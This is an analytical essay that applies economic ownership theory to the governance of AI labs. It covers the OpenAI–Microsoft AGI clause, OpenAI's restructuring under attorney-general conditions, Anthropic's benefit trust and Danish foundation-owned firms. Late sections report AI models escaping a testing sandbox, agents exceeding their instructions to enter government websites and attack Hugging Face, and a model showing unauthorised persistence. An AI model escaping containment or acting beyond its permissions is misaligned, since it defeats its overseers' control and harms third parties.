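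AI labs are more secretive about what their models can do than about what they want from them. *When Should the Government Own the Physical Assets* (Schmitz 2024) is closer to this situation. In its model, an NGO can invest in the good, and only the NGO learns the good's quality. Government ownership becomes more attractive if high quality is fairly unlikely, and NGO ownership does otherwise. In an AI lab, the researchers do the work and know how good it is. If most of their projects disappoint, the less informed partner has a stronger case for owning the assets than it would in Besley and Ghatak's model.

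Microsoft had reason to worry about this kind of secrecy. The Decoder reports that Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft hired to reduce its dependence on OpenAI, complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations to share technology. OpenAI shared its methods selectively, and Microsoft's teams struggled to understand how OpenAI's models reasoned in written steps. Microsoft had a contractual right to much of this knowledge, but such a right is hard to enforce when the holder can't tell what is missing.

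The cost of a change can also be private information. Schmitz (2025), in *Public-Private Partnerships, Asymmetric Information, and Incomplete Contracts*, studies a contractor who alone learns what it would cost to adapt a public service to new circumstances. A lab's managers likewise know better than a nonprofit's directors what another month of testing would cost, and they can exaggerate that cost.

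### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft contained a clause that raised several of these problems together. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI licensed it only "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), it could cut off Microsoft's access to later technology. This gave the nonprofit's board a right to take back control when control would matter most. According to The Decoder, the clause was meant to keep such a powerful technology out of the hands of a single profit-driven company.

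Nobody could say when that moment had come. OpenAI's definition, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, is too vague for a court to apply. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the attempts to make it more precise. According to documents reported in 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

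The systems only had to be capable of earning this money, which an accountant could not check. The board could declare "sufficient AGI" based on a forecast. Microsoft had to approve the method behind the forecast, so the contract gave each side something close to a veto on this question.

Each company also had a financial reason to prefer its own definition of AGI. The Decoder reports that Altman suggested AGI was close, while Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and proposed a much harder test, 10% annual growth in the world economy. Microsoft feared that OpenAI would declare AGI early, using one impressive model as its excuse. Even if Altman believed AGI was close, Microsoft could not tell whether he meant it or was bargaining.

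The clause could therefore cause the same kind of hold-up that the cloud provider faced, whose adaptation cost 4 and earned 6. With the same figures for Microsoft, if OpenAI's board can end Microsoft's rights whenever it likes, it can demand half of the 6 for not doing so. Microsoft would keep only 3, less than the work cost, so it wouldn't do the work. If an honest outsider decided whether AGI had arrived, and there was a one in four chance that it would arrive before Microsoft had earned anything, Microsoft would expect to earn 4.5 and would go ahead.

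Microsoft invested heavily despite the clause, perhaps because few people took it seriously at first. By 2025 they did, and Microsoft wanted the clause removed and withheld its approval of the reorganisation. OpenAI refused to drop the clause and considered accusing Microsoft of breaking competition law, a "nuclear option" described in Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025). The negotiators also discussed replacing the term AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have postponed the dispute without settling it.

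The agreement they reached in October 2025, as OpenAI (2025) described it, used an outsider. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Less also depended on the answer:

| What Microsoft had | When it would end under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|
| Rights to OpenAI's models and products | 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier |
| Rights to its confidential research methods | 2030, or when the panel verified AGI, if that was sooner |
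| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Exclusive rights, including the sale of programming access to the models through its own cloud | AGI |

A panel protects the investor against a false declaration, but not against OpenAI failing to make one when it should. Only OpenAI could start the process, and it could have kept quiet about a breakthrough if declaring it had become inconvenient.

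Six months later the parties dropped the milestone. Under the terms it published in April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read those words as the end of the AGI clause. A court can enforce a date and a sum of money, so neither side now has to bargain over how capable the other's models are.

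This was probably good for investment, since Microsoft no longer has to fear an early declaration and OpenAI can plan its payments. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up a power meant to serve its mission. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the smoother partnership would be a gain to both parties. Whether the public also gained depends on whether the board would ever have used the clause, and whether it would have judged the timing well.

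### Many investors at one table

A project with more partners has more negotiations that can fail. If it needs the consent of eleven parties and each negotiation independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 43%. In the running example, the nonprofit loses its advantage at that level, even though no single negotiation looks risky. With two dozen parties, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 71%.

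Most investors in a lab have no such veto, and if one withdraws, the others can continue. A partner whose consent everyone else needs is more dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval, as Axios reported, to carry out a reorganisation it had promised its newer investors. A dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft over the meaning of AGI therefore delayed money from investors who had no part in it.

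Microsoft's partners could have objected that Microsoft was using their money as leverage, but it had no duty to them. In the two-party model, an investor who delays a deal bears half of the loss. When others are waiting too, the investor bears a smaller share and can hold out longer, so the model probably understates how much trouble a veto causes in a lab with many investors.

OpenAI's later funding shows how much easier it is to make deals when consent isn't needed. In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts before anyone else. When OpenAI made its deal with Amazon the following February, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute it, according to Directions on Microsoft. Microsoft took no legal action, and two months later it signed the amended agreement.

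## Whether the nonprofit's control lasts

Every result so far assumes that the project keeps the same owner throughout. But in late 2024 OpenAI planned to remove its nonprofit from control, and it changed course only after talks with two state attorneys general. The possibility of such a transfer can discourage people from contributing even before it happens.

### An owner who would rather not own

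In the school example, the NGO gets a payoff of 3 if it keeps the school and pays the government to finish the work, and 5 if it hands the school over and lets the government finish alone. But Besley and Ghatak point out that if the government expects a handover, it never invests, and the NGO ends up with nothing instead of 3.

The party that cares more about the project is therefore the one tempted to give up control. This problem doesn't arise with private goods, because an owner who has fallen out with a partner does better to keep the asset, even if only to sell it for scrap. The owner of a public good still enjoys it after giving it away.

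In the running example, the nonprofit's temptation to give up control depends on who has invested. Suppose only the investor can invest. A nonprofit that keeps control pays the investor 4 and gains 16. If it handed over the project after the investment, it would pay nothing and gain 20. But an investor who expected this would spend 1 instead of 4, and the nonprofit would gain only 10.

When both can invest, the nonprofit adds 10 units and the investor adds 4. Handing over control would then be a mistake for the nonprofit, because it would have to bargain over its own 10 units and pay the investor 10 instead of 4. With equal spillovers, a nonprofit wants to keep control as long as it has contributed more than the investor. OpenAI's nonprofit now contributes mainly oversight, so it may not meet that condition.

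Besley and Ghatak assume that owners can commit themselves to staying, and suggest in a footnote how they might do it. An owner could design the project from the start so that nobody else could easily complete it. The owner might also have loans, or agreements with suppliers and staff, that would be expensive to transfer. A potential new owner would have reason to be wary too, because an owner who plans to leave has little incentive to keep costs down, and the newcomer might not learn what the project was worth until it was over. These obstacles to a change of owner seem weak in an AI lab whose operating company already employs the staff and signs the contracts.

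### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to put its business into a public benefit corporation that would run itself. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and "pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". A group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee concluded in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

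OpenAI argued that it needed the change because investors would not give enough capital to a company controlled by a charity. Jones, a law professor writing while the plan still stood, describes OpenAI as arguing that its public purpose required more private profit than the tax rules for charities allow. Jones doubts that the tax rules are that strict. Since 1998 the American tax authorities have let charities form joint ventures with investors, as long as the charity remains free to put the public benefit first. Nonprofit hospitals had pressed for this because they needed private money. Jones finds that the rule sets no practical limit on the profit such a venture may pay out. Tax law therefore didn't force OpenAI to end nonprofit control, though investors with other companies to choose from might have.

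This differs from the school example, where the NGO leaves to avoid paying for work that its partner has already done. OpenAI wanted to attract new money, and its investors were asking for change. Those who contributed earlier, including the nonprofit's donors, can't take their contributions back, so a new funding round is not a completely fresh choice of owner. If donors come to expect successful charities to hand their work to investors, they will give less to the next one, just as the government refuses to spend money on the school.

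Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, compared it to an organisation that sets out to save the Amazon rainforest and becomes a lumber company. Jones replies that large profits don't prove OpenAI betrayed its mission, because a charity may earn any amount from its charitable work. Harvard, for example, earns a great deal and is still a charity. Musk owned a competitor, which gave him a commercial reason to obstruct OpenAI.

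Not For Private Gain's objection seems stronger because it concerns control rather than profit. Under the plan, only shareholders could have sued the new company for disregarding its mission, and they might well have gained from the neglect. The attorneys general, who supervise charities, would have lost nearly all their oversight of OpenAI's business once the charity no longer controlled it.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) was still answering a petition against its restructuring. It wrote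 to Bonta that the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

OpenAI may also have wanted to keep the nonprofit in charge to prevent a hostile takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against such a takeover. These rights can protect a company's managers as well as its mission.

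The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the abandoned plan and the result.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full, including management | None beyond its shares | Appoints directors and can veto on safety |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Through the nonprofit | Almost none | Through the nonprofit and the 2025 agreements |
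| Who would govern AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the safety veto |

Not For Private Gain describes the outcome as much better than the original plan but significantly worse than the old structure. It presents the last row as a particular loss, because OpenAI created its commercial subsidiary to pay for AGI that the nonprofit would govern.

### The attorneys general's conditions

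OpenAI completed the reorganisation on 28 October 2025. California's inquiry had lasted a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The conditions appear in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI had signed the day before, and Delaware obtained a very similar list. The main ones are these:

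- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can stop a release even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings and see the papers its directors see.
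- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or give new classes of shares a vote on directors.
- The company must supply the research, models and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material cut in its own rights. California can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

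These terms protect the Foundation well against the company, but they don't stop the Foundation from choosing to give up control. It can appoint directors and veto a sale or a change of mission only while it holds special shares called Class N. The memorandum leaves "the decision whether to relinquish" those shares to the Foundation's own board, which overlaps almost completely with the company's. Besley and Ghatak had to assume that an owner can't give up control this way.

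The Foundation would presumably have to notify California first, since giving up the shares would change who controls the company. But the memorandum doesn't give California a veto. An attorney general who objected would probably have to persuade a court that the directors had breached their duty to the mission, and would have three weeks to prepare.

Investors also have one formal power over the board. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors couldn't take over the board this way, but they could remove a director who seemed too devoted to the mission.

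That vote is hard to win while the Foundation keeps its shares. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support the removal. If it sold its stake, two-thirds of all shares would be enough. Bracy is right that the Foundation could sell all its shares and go on appointing directors, but those directors would be easier to remove.

### The first year

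By late 2026 OpenAI had met the literal terms of the conditions on its board, appointing the second Foundation-only director, Paul Christiano, before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

The critics' complaints about safety are more serious, but harder to tie to the memorandum's terms. They say OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring and dissolved four safety teams over about two years, the last shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to keep any particular team. The critics also claim that the memorandum obliges the Foundation to staff and fund the safety committee properly, but none of its clauses mentions the committee's staff or budget.

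They would have done better to argue that the memorandum should have included such a clause. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that a few part-time directors couldn't effectively oversee a company with thousands of employees. It named five signs that OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. One was a new Foundation director with relevant expertise, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies it. The others were an independent chief executive for the Foundation, a well-resourced safety committee, better public information, and directors who kept their two roles apart, which outsiders can't easily judge.

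Enforcers have at least been investigating. Bracy reported in July that California had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, and in September Bonta's office said it was investigating the Hugging Face attack. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A congressional committee is looking into Sam Altman's private interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, these include stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

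California may hesitate to take OpenAI to court, however, because it also wants the company to stay. Its memorandum opens by citing OpenAI's thousands of jobs and its contribution of more than a billion dollars a year to the state's economy, and the first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission himself by suing the company and Altman for $150 billion, but a jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case still made much information public, including Nadella's account of Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI and details of Altman's investments.

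The verdict leaves enforcement largely to the attorneys general. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Donors may be an unreliable second check, even though they know what they were promised, because a donor rich enough to fight OpenAI in court may well have competing interests, as Musk did.

### Going public

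OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic, according to *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026). It was the third big AI company to file, after Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which was due to start trading that week, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Anthropic made its filing public in October. OpenAI was reportedly still raising money privately in November.

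According to Bracy, OpenAI would be the first charity of its legal type to take a company it controls public. Her coalition has asked the American securities regulator to delay the listing until OpenAI explains how the Foundation's powers could affect shareholders. One of the coalition's concerns is that the company's articles give the Foundation authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining that phrase.

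In the theory, ordinary public shareholders have little claim to control because they supply only cash. A stock market listing could help the nonprofit, since the company could raise money from millions of people instead of from a strategic partner that wants a say in how it operates.

But a listing would also put a visible price on the nonprofit's control. Suppose investors worry that the Foundation will block profitable products, and this lowers the company's market value by $50 billion. If the Foundation gave up control, its 26% stake would gain $13 billion, and the other shareholders could offer it up to $37 billion more. The NGO in the school example gave up control to save a payment of 2, whereas the Foundation could gain billions of dollars to spend on medical research. Its directors might sincerely believe that the money would serve humanity better than a veto they rarely used.

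The new shareholders probably wouldn't resist a transfer of control either. Besley and Ghatak suggest that an owner's commitments to outsiders can discourage a transfer, but this works only if the outsiders want the owner to stay. OpenAI's shareholders would probably be glad if the Foundation gave up control. A listed company would have to disclose such a deal, though, which would give the attorneys general and the press a chance to object.

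### Who can change Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a different weakness. When Anthropic created it, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), finds no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood before the listing. That certificate allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. loops presumes that the shareholders' power to dissolve the trust is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. A separate unpublished agreement may restrict which directors the trust can appoint.

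A trust can also lose its majority by failing to fill a seat. Anthropic's board had seven seats, four of which belonged to the trust. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust hadn't chosen a successor. For about five months, there were three directors on each side, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was normally entitled to break a tie.

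The listing gives the founders a formal role in controlling Anthropic. Anthropic's filing confirms that the trust will elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

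KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes what happens once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed. The directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, so a hostile buyer would need more than one election to replace the board. Anthropic has also provided for the trust's shares disappearing or passing to someone who isn't bound by its mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but that requires them only to balance the mission against other interests. Anthropic says such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility", but in Besley and Ghatak's model an owner should not have this flexibility.

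| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Can it give up its special shares on its own? | Yes, if its board decides to | Not by converting them, under the certificate before the listing |
| Can others overrule it? | Shareholders can remove some directors, but the Foundation replaces them | Founders and employees together can, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Who can act if it neglects its mission? | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | No particular beneficiary |
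| What remained unpublished | The document that sets out the safety committee's powers | The trust agreement, as of early October 2026 |

OpenAI's structure protects the nonprofit better from investors than from its own directors, while Anthropic's trust is more vulnerable to founders, staff and shareholders. Besley and Ghatak's reasoning at first seems to favour Anthropic's approach, because the party that cares more is the one that wants to leave. In the school example, requiring the other side's consent would solve the problem, because the government gets 3 if the NGO stays and only 1 if it goes, so it would refuse. In a lab, the shareholders would probably consent. A better safeguard would be to require the consent of someone who would lose from the transfer, or of an official who represents the public.

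### Reputation instead of law

Parties that expect to deal with each other again may keep promises that no court would enforce. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis study such repeated dealings for public goods. To illustrate with the school example, suppose the NGO and the government could improve a new school every year. The NGO would gain 2 by walking away from this year's school, but the government would then stop investing, and the NGO would lose 3 in every later year. The NGO does better to stay if the chance that the partnership continues each year is at least 40%. The threshold is also 40% in the running example when only the investor can invest, because the nonprofit would gain 4 once and lose 6 in each later round.

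Reputation can also make up for a badly chosen owner. Suppose both parties in the running example promise to invest the ideal amount of 36 each, and that if either breaks the promise, they go back to investing and bargaining as before, with the same owner. The wrong owner makes breaking the promise more tempting, but also makes the aftermath worse, so the parties have more to lose. With the example's square-root form, these two effects cancel exactly, so the promise can hold whoever owns the project, if the chance of another round is at least one half.

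These results depend on later rounds being about as important as the present one. If this year's school were worth ten times as much as any later one, the NGO would gain 20 by leaving, and the chance of another year would have to be at least 87% to keep it from leaving. A lab that thinks it is about to build AGI would be in a similar position, since it might never do anything as important again. Reputation would then be weakest when the nonprofit's control mattered most.

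A reputation also belongs partly to the people who run an organization, and those people can change, as OpenAI's board did after it dismissed Altman. OpenAI has revised the terms between its nonprofit and its investors several times since 2019. Its reputation among donors didn't prevent the 2024 plan, which OpenAI gave up only after the attorneys general intervened.

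## What experiments and existing firms show

The case for nonprofit control has so far rested mostly on models in which each party works out how a future bargain will go and invests accordingly. In *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods: Experimental Evidence*, Kusterer and Schmitz (2018) tested whether real people reason this way.

### A laboratory test

In an experiment with 480 participants, one of two parties could invest in a public good that the two valued differently. If Besley and Ghatak are right, the investing party should put in more when the owner is the party that values the good more.

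This differs from the older rule for private goods only when the party that invests cares less than the other. The figures below show how large the difference could be in the running example. They are what each party would spend if it alone could invest, and they come from the example's invented numbers, not from the experiment.

| Who can invest | Type of good | Spends if it owns the project | Spends if the other party owns it |
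|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit (values a unit at 5) | Private | 30.3 | 7.6 |
| Nonprofit | Public | 25 | 16 |
| Investor (values a unit at 1) | Private | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| Investor | Public | 1 | 4 |

Ownership encourages the party that invests in every case except the last.

Kusterer and Schmitz concluded that their results supported the older theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore but cast "some doubts on the robustness" of Besley and Ghatak's conclusion. *Public goods, property rights, and investment incentives* (Kusterer and Schmitz 2020), the version published two years later, repeats the doubt in its summary but leaves out the claim that the results support the older theory. The wording is mild, and it seems fair to read the result as a warning rather than a refutation.

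Slight generosity might explain why people behave as the older theory predicts but not as the newer one does, though this is speculation. Suppose the investor owns a public project and has done the work. The nonprofit gets 5 from each unit for nothing, and out of fairness it gives the investor 1. The investor's reward as owner rises from 1 to 2, which is what it would get under nonprofit ownership, so the Besley-Ghatak effect disappears. With a private good, the same gift to an investor who doesn't own the project would raise its reward from 1.75 to 2.75. That is still less than the 3.5 it would get as owner, so the older rule still holds.

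If generosity explains the result, the experiment matters less for AI labs, since Microsoft would be unwise to count on gifts when it decides how many engineers to assign to OpenAI. Another possible explanation is that the reasoning is hard. An investor has to see that it will earn more from a project it doesn't control, because the owner will pay to keep it. Companies with lawyers and months to prepare should manage this better than students in a laboratory, though they also face complications that experiments leave out.

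In experiments of this kind, participants usually care about the public good only because the experimenter pays them for each unit. The experiments can therefore test whether people bargain as the theory predicts, but not whether nonprofits care more about the public good than investors do, or whether nonprofit directors act on that concern.

### Parents and custody

Economists have applied the same theory to divorce. A child's welfare is a public good for the parents, since both still benefit from it after they separate. Custody then resembles ownership, and divorce a breakdown in bargaining.

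*The Economics of Child Custody* (Rasul 2006) models spouses who decide how much to invest in their child during the marriage and who will have custody if they divorce. The custody arrangement affects how much of the gain from the marriage each spouse can claim, and therefore how much each invests in the child. Rasul finds that easier divorce can affect children by changing what parents invest during the marriage, how likely they are to divorce, and who gets custody if they do.

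In Francesconi and Muthoo's *An Economic Model of Child Custody* (2003), the best arrangement depends on technology as well as preferences, unlike in Besley and Ghatak's model. It can be best to give custody to the parent who values the child's welfare less.

Both papers are theoretical, so they extend the argument without testing it. Custody would be a promising place to test it, because laws change on known dates and affect thousands of families at once. Researchers could compare how much time and money parents spend on their children before and after a change that favours one parent, but no similar comparison exists for AI labs.

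### Companies that foundations own

Much more evidence about nonprofits as owners comes from Denmark, where many large companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, belong to industrial foundations. These are independent nonprofits whose main purpose is to preserve a business. A founder typically sets one up by donating shares in an existing company, and cannot take them back.

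*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies in any given year. It excluded financial firms and very small ones.

| | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Share of assets financed by the owners' capital | 52% | 42% |
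| Closed, merged or sold | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Chance of surviving more than 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Much of the difference in survival could come from the way foundations begin. Founders usually donate companies that are already successful, so foundation-owned firms have outlasted many of their competitors by the time the foundation takes over.

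Size also complicates the comparison, because the foundation-owned firms had over twenty times as many employees on average. Thomsen and colleagues therefore made separate comparisons with large companies and with family firms. After adjusting for size, profits and industry, their estimates imply that the odds of closing or being absorbed in a given year were about 36% lower for foundation-owned firms than for others, and about 58% lower among firms with at least 100 employees. The difference between foundation-owned and family firms was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having a committed controlling owner, whether a nonprofit or a family.

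The Danish figures give some reason to doubt the common worry that nonprofit owners will tolerate bad managers because no shareholder stands to get rich by replacing them. Managers of foundation-owned firms generally left less often, except when the firm made a loss. In the comparison with family firms, a loss-making year raised the number of departing managers by about 0.11 per foundation-owned firm and by less than 0.01 per family firm. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that family owners find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives.

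The index of long-term behaviour covers investment, employees and finance. The overall difference between foundation-owned firms and the rest is small, at 0.02, and comes mostly from finance. On the employee measures, foundation-owned firms did no better. This is some evidence against the hope that nonprofit ownership will draw extra effort from staff, although these accounting figures measure effort only very indirectly.

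Foundation-owned companies tend to be about as profitable as listed companies with ordinary investors, but they take less risk and grow more slowly. They also score higher on environmental, social and governance ratings, by 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points in a 28-country study described in IE's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*.

In a correction to their study, *Corrigendum*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) added that nine industrial foundations, the kind of owner they studied, had helped to fund the project. The nine included the Novo Nordisk Foundation. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but the original article should have included the disclosure.

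### Earning money or enforcing a mission

Even if nonprofit ownership helps Danish firms survive, the reasons may have little to do with a public mission. *Is It Really About Purpose?*, Eldar and Ørberg's summary of their 2025 research, distinguishes two reasons for a nonprofit to control a business. The first is to earn income for charitable causes, which is why Carlsberg's foundation controls a brewery. The second is to make the business itself pursue a social aim that ordinary owners would probably abandon. Their examples include companies that employ disadvantaged people, fair-trade organisations and AI labs concerned with safety.

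The Besley-Ghatak result applies to nonprofits that value what the project produces. A foundation that wants dividends from a brewery wants a private good, and the older theory covers that case. Most of the Danish evidence seems to come from foundations of this sort, so it is of little help in judging whether a mission-driven owner would get more effort from its partners.

A foundation that wants income may keep too much money in the business and give too little to charity. Eldar and Ørberg consider this risk fairly small, because the foundation and any outside investors both want steady earnings. They worry more about nonprofits that exist to enforce a mission, and use OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft as their example. They argue that the law should put less weight on a nonprofit's independence from its founders and donors, and more on its independence from financial investors.

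Eldar and Ørberg explain that under American law, a private foundation may own a business only if the business pays out all its income and has no outside investors. Public charities don't face this rule. OpenAI's nonprofit was a public charity, so OpenAI could take billions of dollars from Microsoft while the nonprofit controlled it.

Some organisations combine both purposes. The clothing company Patagonia sends its profits to a nonprofit, while a separate trust protects its environmental aims. At the OpenAI Foundation, a single board is responsible for both. The Danish record gives some reason to expect such a board to be a patient investor, but it doesn't settle whether the board would give up income for the mission.

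### Firms that pay money out

The biggest difference between Danish foundations and AI labs is the direction in which money flows. The Danish foundations gave 18.1 billion kroner (about $2.6 billion) to charitable purposes in 2023, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*. In *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai that OpenAI's operating loss rose from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second. That second-quarter loss is nearly five times what the foundations gave in a year.

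A company that pays for its own growth doesn't have to please investors. Danish foundations can be patient partly because they keep profits in the business, borrow little and rarely sell shares. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit their firms' access to capital, since outside funding may be expensive once the foundation's own money runs out. A brewery can accept slower growth, but an AI lab that grew only as fast as its profits allowed would probably have fallen far behind its competitors by now.

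The firms in the Danish study therefore rarely faced the situation that matters most here, in which a nonprofit owner needs an investor's next payment and the investor dislikes one of its decisions. These firms are probably most comparable to a mature AI lab that earns enough to finance itself. The survival evidence doesn't show how well a nonprofit keeps control in the expensive years before a lab reaches that point.

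### Costly decisions at AI labs

AI labs have recently made several decisions that seem to put safety ahead of money. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it. 刘 reports that the pause lasted two weeks for the newest models intended for release, and that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards.

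OpenAI also began to monitor this training more closely, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Investors were already disappointed by its growth at the time. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion.

In late September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. A week later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour.

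Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

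| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it delayed | Reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest run for longer | Training of its most advanced models, then the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks |
| Reason it gave | Safety work had to catch up with the models | The model and its safeguards weren't good enough | A higher standard of security and alignment |
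| Had something just gone wrong? | Yes | Yes | No, according to Amodei |

The delay at Anthropic probably slowed dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so it can start the later run with better methods.

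Anthropic's other new rule could matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout a period of very rapid progress, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later and nearly all office work about four weeks later. With the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, AI would take over the research about two months later and the office work three and a half to five months later.

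It is also unclear what the delay cost Anthropic's investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, but shareholders evidently didn't see the news as a disaster. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes does, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes left no choice by circumstances.

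Besley and Ghatak's result concerns how much each party contributes, and none of these decisions quite fits it. A pause is a use of the owner's right to stop. Anthropic's transfer of 100 people to safety work comes closer because it is an investment in the public good. But the theory's more surprising prediction is that the investor will contribute more under nonprofit control, and a count of Anthropic's staff can't show whether Amazon's engineers worked harder.

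### Why a few labs can't settle it

OpenAI and Anthropic both have mission-bound controllers, and both slowed down, but the published accounts attribute the decisions to executives and researchers. Altman announced the August pause and Amodei the November one. In September, according to Beaumont, OpenAI acted on concerns from its own researchers. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust may have influenced these decisions privately, or the executives may have known that their controllers would approve. We would want evidence of either before concluding that ownership mattered.

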